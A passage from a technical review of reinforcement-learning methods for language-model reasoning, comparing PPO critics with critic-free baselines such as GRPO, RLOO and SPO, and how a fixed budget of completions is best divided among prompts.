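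Across all the solutions, the PPO critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint, about the same as random guessing, and 45.9% of the time at the last, which is worse than guessing.

TPPO's critic was slightly better. In the cleanest test, which trained several critics on the same fixed policy, it got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the standard critic. Excluding changes small enough to be measurement noise raised these figures to 53.9% and 51.2%.

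Wang and colleagues report a much larger improvement in how often the advantages had the right sign. From step 200 onwards, TPPO's did so 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's. That gap probably reflects differences between the policies more than between the critics. With λ = 1 the advantage is R − V, which is positive for any right answer and negative for any wrong one as long as the critic's prediction V lies between 0 and 1. Mismatches therefore arise mainly when all 128 continuations end the same way as the original answer, because the reference advantage is then exactly zero and the critic's advantage almost never is.

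Such settled positions were more common with the PPO-trained policy. At step 500, the measured success rate changed in 48.6% of PPO's intervals and 67.6% of TPPO's. This 19.0-point difference is close to the 19.4-point gain in sign accuracy, and the two figures stay within two points of each other at every checkpoint.

### Does the critic do more than set a baseline for the prompt?

Unlike RLOO and GRPO, PPO can credit each token separately. With λ = 1, the difference between neighbouring tokens' advantages depends only on the critic:

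Âₜ − Âₜ₊₁ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the critic gets the direction of this change right only half the time, the differences in the credit it assigns are mostly noise. The critic still gives a rough estimate of how hard the problem is, but a group of eight completions provides that without a critic.

*SPPO* (2026) raises the possibility that PPO is unstable because it assigns credit token by token, rather than because values are too hard to learn. SPPO's critic predicts one success rate for the whole prompt, and every token in a completion gets the same advantage. In the k = 8 experiments by Wang and colleagues, SPPO without token-level predictions scored 1.0 points above ordinary PPO in maths with the smaller model and 0.5 above with the larger one.

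The Open-Reasoner-Zero team thinks its critic did do more. StepFun, which supported the project, says on its *open reasoner zero* page that the team chose PPO over GRPO because the critic can spot bad patterns such as endless repetition. GRPO cannot distinguish a sound correct answer from one that contains a repetitive loop. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* reports that its critic gave repetitive text low values.

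The critic's low values in loops don't conflict with its near-chance results on maths steps, because a loop is much easier to recognise than a mistake in algebra. But the low values don't straightforwardly explain the benefit. With λ = 1, a low V inside the loop raises the advantage, R − V, for the tokens there. The most negative advantages fall on the tokens just before the loop, where V was still high. StepFun reports that PPO's advantages on repetitive tokens were more negative than GRPO's, whereas low values alone would make them less negative.

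VAPO provides better evidence that a critic can follow a solution. Yue and colleagues set λ for each completion according to its length in tokens:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × length)

For a 10,000-token answer, λ is 0.998, so the final reward's weight in the first token's advantage is only about two billionths. Even 2,500 tokens from the end, the weight is below 1%. Through most of the answer, a token's advantage consists almost entirely of changes in the critic's predictions over the next several hundred tokens. The model probably could not have reached 60% if those changes had been no better than chance.

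VAPO's critic had several advantages over the critics that did badly in the tests above. It was probably larger, it trained on a fixed policy before the policy began to change, and it saw 8,192 completions per training step instead of 512. Yue and colleagues didn't measure how well it judged individual steps, and they list no run with λ = 1 for the policy, which would have shown how much the critic's predictions within an answer contributed. Their choice of λ makes the policy depend on those predictions, so it should do harm when they are poor. This may also help explain the poor rerun on the 4-billion-parameter model.

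TPPO's gain doesn't seem to come from a better baseline for the prompt either. In the figures Wang and colleagues report, the critic's first prediction, made before the answer begins, corresponds to a success rate of about 49%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. If those figures describe a trained critic, its first prediction is nearly the same for easy and hard problems, which makes it a worse starting baseline than the average reward of eight completions. A variant with a separate output for the first prediction gave more varied predictions and trained less stably.

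TPPO still beat GRPO by 6.2 and 7.4 points in maths. This advantage presumably comes from the critic updating its predictions as the answer is generated, although the predictions moved in the right direction only slightly more often than chance. Part of the gain may instead come from side effects on training, since TPPO's policy received smaller gradients than PPO's and its answers stayed varied for longer.

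## With total completions fixed, is it better to draw many prompts once or few prompts many times?

In theory, single-sample PPO makes the best use of a fixed number of completions, because each repeated prompt takes the place of a new one. Experiments haven't confirmed this. In one experiment, PPO scored 5 points higher with 16 completions per prompt than with 1. In another, which may not have held the total equal, it scored the same with 8 as with 1. For GRPO, the best number of completions per prompt rises with the budget and can reach the hundreds in long runs.

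Only experiments that hold total completions fixed test this question directly. Many others draw more completions per prompt without cutting prompts or steps, so any gain could come from having more data. But if the extra completions bring no gain, drawing them while cutting prompts or steps would probably bring none either.

### VAPO: 16 completions per prompt beat one

The full recipe in *VAPO* draws 16 completions for each of 512 prompts and scored 60 on AIME 2024. It scored 55 without this "group sampling".

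The run that scored 55 almost certainly drew one completion for each of 8,192 prompts, although Yue and colleagues don't say so outright. Their ordinary PPO run sampled this way. They list seven changes to that run and then remove them one at a time, so removing group sampling should restore the original sampling. They also present group sampling as one of two ways to use a fixed computational budget. If the run did draw one completion per prompt, both runs generated 8,192 completions per round and took 16 gradient steps on them.

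Five points on AIME is only one and a half problems out of 30, but with 32 attempts at each problem, random variation in the sampled answers gives the difference a standard error below about 2.2 points. The full recipe's score was also similar in repeated runs. Yue and colleagues report no repeats of the run without group sampling, though, so its lower score may be due to chance. Even if the gain is real, it is the smallest of the seven.

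Yue and colleagues attribute the gain to "richer contrastive signals". Suppose the policy solves a problem 5% of the time. A group of 16 completions then contains at least one correct answer on 56% of visits to that problem. The expected number of correct answers over the whole run is the same whether completions are drawn singly or in groups, but in a group a correct answer nearly always arrives alongside wrong answers to the same problem.

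It is clear why this would help GRPO, which compares answers within a group, but less clear why it would help PPO, which doesn't. The variance formulas don't explain the gain either. If VAPO's training problems resemble those in DAPO-Math-17k, drawing 16 completions per prompt should raise the variance of PPO's gradient by about 3%. That increase is too small to matter much, and higher variance should hurt training rather than help it.

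### TPPO: eight completions per prompt tied with one

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with ordinary PPO at k = 1 and k = 8. Average maths accuracy was 37.4% at k = 1 and 37.5% at k = 8. On the three general reasoning tests, average accuracy was 66.8% and 67.6%, respectively.

The maths averages tie because larger differences on individual benchmarks cancel out. The k = 8 run led by 4.7 points on AMC and 4.1 on AIME 2024, but trailed by 5.1 on Minerva and 3.7 on AIME 2026. With this much variation, one run at each setting is probably too few to detect an effect of a point or two. The study's other two versions of PPO did slightly better in maths at k = 8, SPPO by 0.7 points and TPPO by 1.0.

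The study doesn't show that total completions were equal. Its appendix gives a batch size of 64 prompts for this model, with no separate value for k = 1. Each step therefore seems to have used 64 completions at k = 1 and 512 at k = 8. Wang and colleagues don't give the total number of steps for either run, which leaves two main possibilities:

- If the steps were equal, PPO generated eight times as many completions at k = 8 and gained almost nothing from them.
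- If the total completions were equal, PPO took eight times as many steps at k = 1, and many small updates worked as well as fewer large ones.

The VAPO experiment kept the number of completions per step constant, so neither possibility matches it. An equivalent run here would have used 512 prompts with one completion each.

| | *VAPO* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
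| Prompts × k per step, low k | 8,192 × 1 (implied) | 64 × 1 |
| Prompts × k per step, high k | 512 × 16 | 64 × 8 |
| Total completions | Equal if steps were equal | Unknown |
| Score, low k v high k | 55 v 60 (AIME 2024) | 37.4 v 37.5 (seven maths tests) |

### What could explain the difference?

The two experiments tested different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Still, it is odd that PPO gained 5 points from rearranging its completions in one study and nothing in the other, where it may have used eight times as many. Besides chance and the difference in model size, there are at least three possible explanations.

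One possible explanation is that VAPO relies more on its critic, because its λ is below 1, whereas Wang and colleagues used λ = 1. A critic that sees one answer per problem can reduce its error a lot just by estimating how hard the problem is. Sixteen answers to the same problem, some right and some wrong, push it to learn what distinguishes them. If repeated samples improve the critic in this way, VAPO should benefit more than ordinary PPO. Neither study measured the critic's accuracy at both values of k, so this is a guess.

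Another possible explanation is the number of passes over the data. VAPO's main run lasted about 312 rounds. If its training set was the size of DAPO's, about 17,000 problems, the 8,192 × 1 run would have gone through the set about 150 times in 312 rounds, compared with 9 times for the 512 × 16 run. Each problem would have received about 150 completions either way. Every run would have covered all the problems, so repeating prompts within a step would have had little downside. The runs in the TPPO study probably made far fewer passes, since 500 steps of 64 prompts cover its 30,000 problems only once.

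Problem difficulty may also matter. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO at k = 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 and compared the runs at equal total completions. On hard problems, which the model initially solved at most one time in 16, larger k consistently did better. On easier problems, which it initially solved 30–60% of the time, scores levelled off sooner and differed less among the larger values of k. This fits Yue and colleagues' view that group sampling helps when correct answers are rare.

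However, the smallest k in that PPO sweep equals the largest in the VAPO comparison, so the sweep doesn't test k = 1. It also appears to follow the study's main protocol, in which runs with larger k take fewer steps rather than drawing fewer prompts per step. Cheng and colleagues didn't retune PPO's settings extensively. The sweep shows that PPO can benefit from a large k at a fixed budget, but it doesn't show that one completion per prompt is a poor choice.

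### Adding completions to GRPO groups

Two recent papers enlarged GRPO's groups without reducing the number of prompts, and both found small effects. Both used the larger groups as a control for a new method that generates extra completions.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *QLPO*, doubled GRPO's group size from 8 to 16. Accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks, barely changed, while answers became longer and training took about twice as long:

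| Model | Accuracy, k = 8 | Accuracy, k = 16 | Average length in tokens, k = 8 v 16 | Training time at k = 16, relative to k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 58.4% | 58.2% | 12,419 v 14,734 | 2.13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.0% | 43.3% | 2,095 v 2,315 | 1.74 |

At a fixed budget, the k = 16 runs would have had to stop halfway or use half as many prompts per step. Neither change seems likely to have helped, so k = 8 was probably at least as good a use of the budget in these experiments.

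Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) increased the completions per prompt from 8 to 32 with both GRPO and DAPO in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*. They trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 7,498 maths questions and measured pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 answers is correct. They describe the gains from the extra completions as modest. Their reported margins on AIME 2024 and 2025 imply gains of about 1 to 3.5 points, if those margins are measured against DAPO, the stronger of the two baselines.

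These experiments may understate what larger groups can do, because neither team raised the learning rate. Cheng and colleagues compared three ways of setting it when the number of completions per step rose from 1,024 to 8,192. Raising it in proportion to the square root of the batch size worked best. Models learned faster than with a constant rate, and training was more stable than with a rate proportional to the batch size. By that rule, if each update covered proportionally more completions, the learning rate for the larger groups should have been about 1.4 times as high in Chen and colleagues' experiment and twice as high in Le and colleagues' experiment.

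The choice of measure also matters, because a larger group is more likely to include a rare correct answer, which may help pass@32 more than average accuracy. In the earlier Countdown experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy fell as GRPO's groups grew.

### Dividing a fixed budget with GRPO

Cheng and colleagues provide the most extensive evidence on fixed budgets. They used about 120,000 GPU-hours to vary the number of prompts per step from 32 to 1,024 and k from 8 to 2,048, mostly with GRPO. They measured the budget in total completions and found nearly the same pattern when they counted tokens instead.

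With 32 prompts per step and a fixed total, drawing more completions per prompt (k) meant taking fewer steps. Runs with small k improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with larger k started more slowly but kept improving for longer. The best k therefore rose with the budget. On the easier problems, the best k reached 512, and 2,048 brought no further gain. On the hard problems, the best k levelled off sooner, and k = 512 gave a lower final score than smaller groups. Cheng and colleagues suggest that with very large groups, too much of the budget goes to problems the model still can't solve.

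Cheng and colleagues also fixed the number of completions per step and varied how many prompts shared them, which is closer to the VAPO experiment. On the easier problems, short runs did best with more prompts and long runs with more completions per prompt. On the hard problems the pattern was irregular, and more prompts were sometimes better in runs of intermediate length. They recommend fewer prompts with more completions each when training can pass over the same problems several times, and suggest that more prompts may be better when it can't.

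The dataset's size also limits the best k. With 6,000 training problems, performance improved up to k = 512. With 500 problems, the best k was 256, and k = 512 led to overfitting.

These results are surprising if we consider one problem in isolation. For a simplified policy trained on a single problem, Cheng and colleagues give a bound on how far the policy is from optimal after t steps:

distance from optimal ≤ a constant × ( A/(k·t) + B/t )

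Here A reflects the noise in the gradient, and B is a much smaller constant that doesn't depend on the noise. Doubling k and halving the number of steps leaves the first term unchanged and doubles the second. In theory, then, more steps are better than larger groups, but in the experiments larger groups often did better.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, in which an update that helps on one problem makes the model worse at another. They compared k = 8 with k = 128 on the easier problems at equal total completions. With k = 8, the model's success rates moved towards the extremes, and it ended up almost never solving some problems that it had solved at least 30% of the time at first. With k = 128, progress was more even. Interference doesn't depend on where the baseline comes from, so it may also explain why PPO did better with larger k.

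They also tested whether larger groups help GRPO by making its baseline more accurate. With 128 prompts per step, they compared three versions:

- 64 completions for both the baseline and the gradient
- 256 completions for the baseline, with 64 of them used for the gradient
- 256 completions for both

The first two versions performed about equally well, and the third did best. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from broader exploration and not from a more accurate baseline. But the baseline had almost no room to improve, because by the formula for RLOO, the noise in an average of 64 rewards adds less than 2% to the variance of the advantage. A more accurate baseline could still be the main benefit of going from k = 2 to k = 8. The third version also averages its gradient over four times as many completions as the other two, so its better result may not come from exploration.

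### Small groups when prompts are varied

Cheng and colleagues trained only on maths problems, where differences between prompts add little noise. Small groups may do better when the subjects are mixed. Choi and colleagues trained two models on 92,000 prompts in maths, code, science, logic, simulation and tables, giving RLOO with k = 2 the same compute budget as DAPO with k = 8. Across 17 benchmarks, RLOO averaged 56.4% and DAPO 56.8% on Qwen3-4B, while on OLMo-3-7B RLOO averaged 48.3% and DAPO 48.0%.

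This is only indirect evidence about k, because RLOO and DAPO are different algorithms and equal compute doesn't necessarily mean equal numbers of completions. But RLOO kept up even though its baseline at k = 2 comes from only one other answer. Choi and colleagues argue that the greater variety of prompts made up for the poor baseline.

Their estimates of gradient noise on Qwen3-4B support this, as they were lower for RLOO than for DAPO throughout training, even after correcting for the different scales of the two methods' advantages. By the RLOO variance formula, k = 2 gives less noise than k = 8 only if the variance within prompts is less than seven times the variance between them. On the real maths datasets in the earlier table, that ratio was in the hundreds. A ratio below seven seems low even for a mixture of subjects, so the noise estimates, which come from statistics kept by the Adam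 optimizer, may not be comparable between the two methods.

Repeating prompts can also save compute, because a model has to process a prompt before answering it but can reuse that work for further answers to the same prompt. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a bound on sampling error to derive the best allocation of compute. If every completion takes the same amount of compute, it is better to use more prompts. If reading a new prompt takes extra compute, the best k grows with the two-thirds power of the ratio of reading compute to answering compute. For example, if prompts took eight times as much compute to read, the best k would be four times as large. This matters more for summarising long documents than for short maths problems with long solutions.

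### One k for both methods, or the best k for each?

Using the same k for both methods makes the result easier to explain, because neither has more data or more varied prompts. It also prevents an experimenter from tuning k for a favoured method while leaving the other at its default.

There is little sign that using the same k for every method handicaps PPO, even though PPO doesn't need to repeat prompts. VAPO did better at k = 16 than at k = 1, and ordinary PPO did about as well at k = 8 as at k = 1 in the TPPO study. The comparisons at k = 8 in the previous section therefore probably didn't put PPO at a serious disadvantage.

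The group-based methods may be at a disadvantage. Kazemnejad and colleagues, for example, tuned k only for PPO and chose 8, while Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that GRPO can need far more than eight completions per prompt in a long run. But PPO also improved with larger k in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so it isn't clear which method a common k = 8 would limit more.

The fairest way to choose between the methods is to compare them with the same total completions, each at its best k, because whoever uses them can choose k. Comparing them at a common k is more useful for finding out why one method wins.

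A single set of runs can do both. With 8,192 completions per step and the same number of steps, the runs could be:

| Prompts × k | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 × 1 | yes | impossible |
| 2,048 × 4 | yes | yes |
| 512 × 16 | yes | yes |
| 128 × 64 | yes | yes |

Comparing the best run in each column shows which method uses the budget better, and the rows with two runs compare the methods at the same k. Every step has the same number of completions, so the learning rate doesn't need adjusting for batch size, but each method still needs its own tuned learning rate.

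This design tests PPO at four values of k and RLOO at three, so PPO has one more chance to produce a high score. If all settings were equally good and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of four would beat the best of three by about 0.2 points on average. To remove this small advantage, the experimenter can choose each method's k from one set of runs and then compare the methods on new runs with different random seeds.

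The best k can depend on the measure of success, so the measure has to be chosen in advance. Cheng and colleagues found that on their easier problems, GRPO needed a larger k to maximise the share of problems with all four answers right than to maximise the share with at least one right. On the hard problems, GRPO needed a larger k to maximise the share with at least one right.

It may be best to vary k, the number of completions per prompt, instead of fixing it. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) keeps the total number of completions fixed but varies k between prompts and between passes over the data, giving more completions to prompts the model is likely to learn from. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several other methods of this kind, including some that decide during sampling whether to draw another completion. If GRPO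 uses such a scheme and PPO keeps a fixed k, the comparison tests the scheme as well as the algorithm, even when both generate the same number of completions.

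## Can a critic-free method be tested against PPO at one sample per prompt?

RLOO and GRPO can't run with one completion per prompt, but some other critic-free methods can, because they don't compute their baselines from a group of completions. Comparing such a method with single-sample PPO tests how much the critic helps when both methods generate the same number of completions. The clearest of these tests have opposite results, and they provide little evidence about RLOO or GRPO.

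Switching from PPO to RLOO removes the critic and adds a group of samples for each prompt, whose average reward replaces the critic as the baseline. A critic-free method with one sample per prompt (k = 1) removes the critic without adding a group. If it matches PPO, the critic was unnecessary in that experiment, but if it does worse, a method with a group baseline might still have outperformed PPO.

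### Where can the baseline come from?

The simplest baseline is a moving average of past rewards on all prompts. In Ahmadian and colleagues' runs, REINFORCE with this baseline did slightly better than vanilla policy gradient, which has a critic.

A moving average lags when rewards change. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a writing task and twice changed which style was rewarded. Their moving average covered the last 128 rewards, so after each change it still included rewards from before the change. Rewards recovered faster and reached a higher level with a critic than with the moving average.

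Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, use the current batch instead:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation)

Including a completion's own reward in the mean has almost no effect in a batch of 1,024. Using one standard deviation for the whole batch also avoids GRPO's bias towards very easy and very hard prompts.

The weakness is that every prompt gets the same baseline. If the batch mean is 0.5, the baseline is off by 0.4 for a prompt that the policy solves 90% of the time. *BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports measured standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.31 in success rates across the prompts in a batch. If the average success rate is 50%, the variance formulas show that a batch mean is exactly as accurate as RLOO's baseline at k = 4 when the standard deviation is 0.25. At 0.21 it is about as accurate as RLOO's at k = 6, and at 0.31 it is less accurate than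 RLOO's at k = 3.

Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), the method of Xu and Ding, keeps a separate estimate v for each prompt. After every visit, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the new reward:

v ← v + η(R − v)

The step size η comes from two running counts, α for successes and β for failures, which also give the estimate v = α/(α + β). Before adding a new result, SPO multiplies both counts by a factor ρ between 0.875 and 0.96, so that older results count less. ρ is smaller when the policy has changed more since the prompt was last sampled. The estimate depends mostly on the last 8 to 25 results.

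Suppose the counts are 4 and 4, so v = 0.5, and the next answer is correct. SPO subtracts the value of v from before the update, which keeps the gradient unbiased, so the answer's advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With ρ = 0.875, the counts then become 4.5 and 3.5, and v rises to 0.56. SPO also normalises the advantages across the batch. The starting counts come from eight completions per prompt that the model generates before training.

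*V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a pretrained model that predicts a policy's success on prompts it hasn't been run on. The model takes as input the prompt and a record of the policy's results on other prompts. The record changes as the policy improves, while the model's weights stay fixed. On the first pass through the data, V0 ranked solved prompts above failed ones in 88–89% of comparisons, and an ordinary critic did so in 64–73%. Over all passes the gap was smaller, and for one of the three policies it almost disappeared. Zhang and colleagues use these predictions to decide how many completions GRPO should draw for each prompt, but they don't test V0 as the baseline for training at k = 1.

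| Baseline | Information it uses | Differs between prompts? | Critic-free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | Earlier rewards on all prompts | No | Yes |
| Batch mean (REINFORCE++) | Current rewards on all prompts | No | Yes |
| Running estimate (SPO) | Earlier rewards on the same prompt | Yes | Yes |
| V0 | The prompt and the policy's results on other prompts | Yes | Only in that its weights stay fixed |
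| PPO's critic | The prompt and the text so far | Yes, and between tokens | No |

V0 is still a network that predicts reward, so comparing it with PPO would mean comparing two critics. The small predictor that Choi and colleagues train is a borderline case. Its input is the policy's internal states, which avoids a second large network, but it has to learn alongside the policy as a critic does. It also takes each completion's baseline from a second completion, so it doesn't work at k = 1.

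### Does a batch mean do as well as a group mean?

Hu, Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 prompts with a learned reward model. On a chat benchmark, REINFORCE++ at k = 1 scored 46.7, GRPO at k = 4 scored 46.8 and RLOO at k = 4 scored 44.6. ReMax scored 45.1. It draws one extra completion as a baseline, so the paper lists it as "1+1".

The total number of completions each method generated is less clear. The paper counts batch size in completions, so a batch of 1,024 holds 1,024 prompts at k = 1 and 256 at k = 4. If every method used the same batch size and number of steps, they all generated the same number of completions. If every method made one pass over the prompts, REINFORCE++ generated 20,000 completions, ReMax 40,000, and GRPO and RLOO 80,000 each. REINFORCE++'s tie with GRPO would be more impressive in the second case, because it would have used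 a quarter as many completions.

This experiment doesn't include PPO. The only version of REINFORCE++ that Hu, Liu and colleagues compare with PPO samples groups and subtracts the group mean. On maths problems with a Python tool, that version averaged 24.1%, GRPO 22.6% and PPO 21.9%. The result doesn't show how REINFORCE++ at k = 1 would do against PPO.

Gong, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on DAPO's maths problems for 300 steps. At each step they sampled either one completion for each of 512 prompts or eight for each of 64 prompts, so every run generated 153,600 completions. They made this comparison with three policy updates: GRPO's; GPG's, which drops PPO's probability ratio; and GSPO's, which computes the ratio for a whole completion instead of for each token. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks, in per cent.

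| Policy update | No baseline, k = 1 | Batch mean, k = 1 | Group mean, k = 8 | BASIS, k = 1, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.2 | 43.1 | 47.1 | 47.3 |
| GPG | 22.7 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GSPO | 45.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 48.1 |

The group mean beat the batch mean by 4.0 points with GRPO's update but by only 0.7 with GSPO's. BASIS, the study's own method, gives each prompt a weighted average of the other prompts' rewards. Its results ranged from about 2 points below the group mean's to slightly above them, with half as many training completions. But its weights depend on samples that the untrained model generates for every prompt beforehand, and these aren't counted as training completions.

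How the code averages the loss also matters. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlashREINFORCE* that a batch mean balances positive and negative advantages across completions, but not across tokens. Suppose a batch has a correct answer of 1,000 tokens and a wrong one of 3,000, with advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. If the code averages over all 4,000 tokens, the wrong answer gets three times the weight of the correct one, and the update mostly pushes probabilities down.

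In the tool-use experiment, about 150 updates with token averaging raised the share of answers that hit the length limit from 18.8% to 45.3%. Averaging within each completion first kept the share at 17.2%. Group means are less prone to this problem when answers to the same prompt have similar lengths. A batch mean can therefore perform worse than a group mean because of how the loss is averaged, even if the batch mean is an adequate baseline.

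Hu, Zhang and colleagues compared a batch mean at 128 prompts × 1 sample with a group mean at 32 prompts × 4 samples, averaging the loss within completions and keeping the data and all other settings the same. The batch mean led by 0.43 points on average over 30 evaluations on AIME 2024 and 2025 but trailed by 0.22 over the last seven, so the two were effectively tied.

However, the training set contained only problems that the model initially solved 20–80% of the time, which excludes the very easy and very hard prompts where a batch mean is least accurate. If success rates were evenly spread over that range, the batch mean would start out about as accurate as RLOO's baseline at k = 8. A tie with groups of four is therefore unsurprising, and it might not hold on a more varied dataset.

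### SPO against GRPO

Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B to solve maths problems with a Python tool and tested it on five competition benchmarks. SPO's average accuracy was 56.0% and GRPO's was 55.7%, up from 48.1% before training. SPO's lead was larger with a majority vote over 32 answers, at 63.8% to 60.4%. More than two-fifths of that 3.4-point lead comes from one benchmark, BRUMO 2025.

SPO and GRPO each generated 2,048 completions per step, SPO from 2,048 prompts and GRPO from 256. If they ran for the same number of steps, they generated the same total, except that SPO also generated eight initial completions per prompt. The full DAPO dataset has 17,398 prompts, and Xu and Ding used only the English ones, so SPO generated at most about 139,000 initial completions, as many as it generates in 68 steps.

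Xu and Ding reply that researchers can reuse the initial estimates across many experiments, and they have published theirs. That is a good answer for someone training the same model on the same data, but a comparison that matches the number of completions should still count the ones used to make those estimates.

The two methods also trained on different mixes of prompts. SPO picks prompts with probability proportional to √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, so it draws a prompt with a 50% success rate almost four times as often as one with a 1% success rate. GRPO drew prompts uniformly. Xu and Ding's ablations don't include SPO with uniform sampling, so the choice of prompts could explain SPO's lead.

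One ablation does isolate the running estimate. Removing it leaves SPO with only batch-wide normalisation, much like REINFORCE++, and accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped substantially. This suggests that a baseline for each prompt can help even at k = 1. But Xu and Ding didn't run PPO, so they don't show whether a critic would have done better than the running estimate.

### PVPO and the cost of reference samples

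Uncounted samples can matter a lot, as *PVPO* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows. The method takes each prompt's baseline from completions by a reference model, which stays fixed between updates every 500 steps. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching documents. With two completions per prompt, not counting the reference model's, PVPO averaged 55.0%, compared with 56.8% for GRPO with five. They report that PVPO used less than 40% of GRPO's compute.

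That figure excludes the reference model's completions, which numbered five per prompt in the main experiments. The run lasted 1,000 steps with a batch size of 8. If the batch size counts prompts, training drew 8,000 prompts from a dataset of 20,000 questions, so it probably used few questions twice. Each question would then have needed seven completions with PVPO, five from the reference model and two in training, compared with five for GRPO. PVPO would save completions only if training used the same questions several times.

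PVPO also benefited from changes to the training data that weren't made for GRPO. Feng and colleagues removed questions that the reference model always answered correctly. For some questions that it never answered correctly, they added correct solutions from a 72-billion-parameter model. With five completions per prompt, the fixed baseline alone raised accuracy from 56.8% to 58.3%, and the data changes raised it further to 61.0%.

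### A critic against a running average

Hou and colleagues compared a critic with a per-prompt baseline at k = 1, starting from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could use Python. The critic-free version kept the last eight rewards for each prompt and used their mean as the baseline. They also ran GRPO with the same number of completions per batch and the same clipping as their own method, SAO. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

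| Method | Prompts × k | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 80.4 | 53.3 |
| Running mean for each prompt | 128 × 1 | 79.8 | 55.3 |
| GRPO with SAO's clipping | 16 × 8 | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| Critic with SAO's clipping only | 128 × 1 | 94.2 | 71.5 |
| SAO, with improved critic training | 128 × 1 | 97.3 | 74.8 |

SAO beat the running mean by 17.5 and 19.5 points, so the critic helped a lot in this experiment. Ahmadian and colleagues found the opposite, but their critics were probably poor. SAO trains its critic twice per batch and freezes part of it for stability. Hou and colleagues also found it essential to pretrain the critic on far more data. Any completions needed for that pretraining should be included in PPO's total.

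The critic did more than set a baseline for each prompt. With SAO's λ, the final reward has a weight of only about one half in the first token's advantage, and the rest of the advantage depends on changes in the critic's predictions. To test the baseline alone, Hou and colleagues would have needed a run with λ = 1.

A critic-free method's loss at k = 1 is little evidence about how well a method would do with a group of samples per prompt. GRPO also has no critic, but its row shows that on both benchmarks it finished only 0.7 points behind the run with a critic and the same clipping. Someone who saw only the k = 1 runs might conclude that training needs a critic, when a group would have done nearly as well.

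Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Groups in Critic-Free RLVR* that groups not only supply a baseline but also prevent false penalties on failed answers. A wrong answer can contain many sound steps, and a negative advantage makes all of them less likely. In a group, correct answers to the same prompt may contain some of the same steps and offset the penalty.

Their own single-sample method avoids penalising tokens in failed answers when the policy gave those tokens a very high probability. According to figures that Hu, Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the method averaged 35.3% on five maths benchmarks, against 36.3% for GRPO at k = 16, with 512,000 completions each. If Wu and colleagues are right, a comparison at k = 1 misses part of what a group contributes, because neither method has a group.

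### What if training rarely repeats a prompt?

A running estimate for each prompt requires repeated visits to that prompt, and Hou and colleagues' running mean needs eight to fill its window. A run of 1,000 steps with 128 completions each would average fewer than eight visits per prompt if the dataset had more than 16,000 prompts. Their running mean could therefore have done so badly partly because it had too little history.

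Hou and colleagues object that SPO and running means rely on prior information about how hard each prompt is. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) raises the concern that stored results go stale as the policy changes. SPO addresses both problems by using the eight initial completions to form a starting estimate and the factor ρ to discount old results. When Xu and Ding removed the starting estimate, training was unstable at first and never reached the same accuracy.

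Matching total completions also provides some of the repeat visits to each prompt that a running estimate needs. In the experiments by Gong, Xu and colleagues, 300 steps covered the dataset 1.1 times at k = 8 and 8.8 times at k = 1. But without initial samples, a running estimate would use only 3.5 earlier rewards on average over a prompt's first eight visits, all from older policies, while RLOO at k = 8 uses seven rewards from the current policy every time.

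The objection is weak for SPO's own experiment, which used 2,048 prompts per step and so covered the dataset in fewer than nine steps. It is much stronger for a dataset of a million prompts, or for live user requests that arrive only once. In those settings, a test at k = 1 has to compare PPO's critic with a moving average, a batch mean, or a pretrained predictor such as V0.

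## If two runs generate the same number of completions, do they cost the same?

PPO needs more compute than RLOO or GRPO for the same number of completions, because it also runs and trains a critic. By the usual count, this raises the arithmetic per completion by two-thirds. Running time rises by a smaller proportion, because generation takes up a much larger share of the time than of the arithmetic, and the critic isn't used in generation. The number of completions reported in a paper can also be lower than the number generated, since several methods generate completions that they never train on.

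### Counting the arithmetic

Let M be the number of parameters in the policy. Processing one token takes about 2M operations, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6M, of which 2M is for processing it and 4M for computing the gradient. For a method with PPO-style clipping and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the account per generated token is:

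| Stage | Policy | Critic of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the token | 2M | none |
| Its probability under the policy that generated it | 2M | none |
| Its probability under the starting (reference) model | 2M | none |
| Predicting the reward | none | 2M |
| Training | 6M | 6M |
| Total | 12M | 8M |

A critic-free method therefore requires 12M operations per token, compared with 20M for PPO. With the same amount of computation, it can generate five completions for every three that PPO generates.

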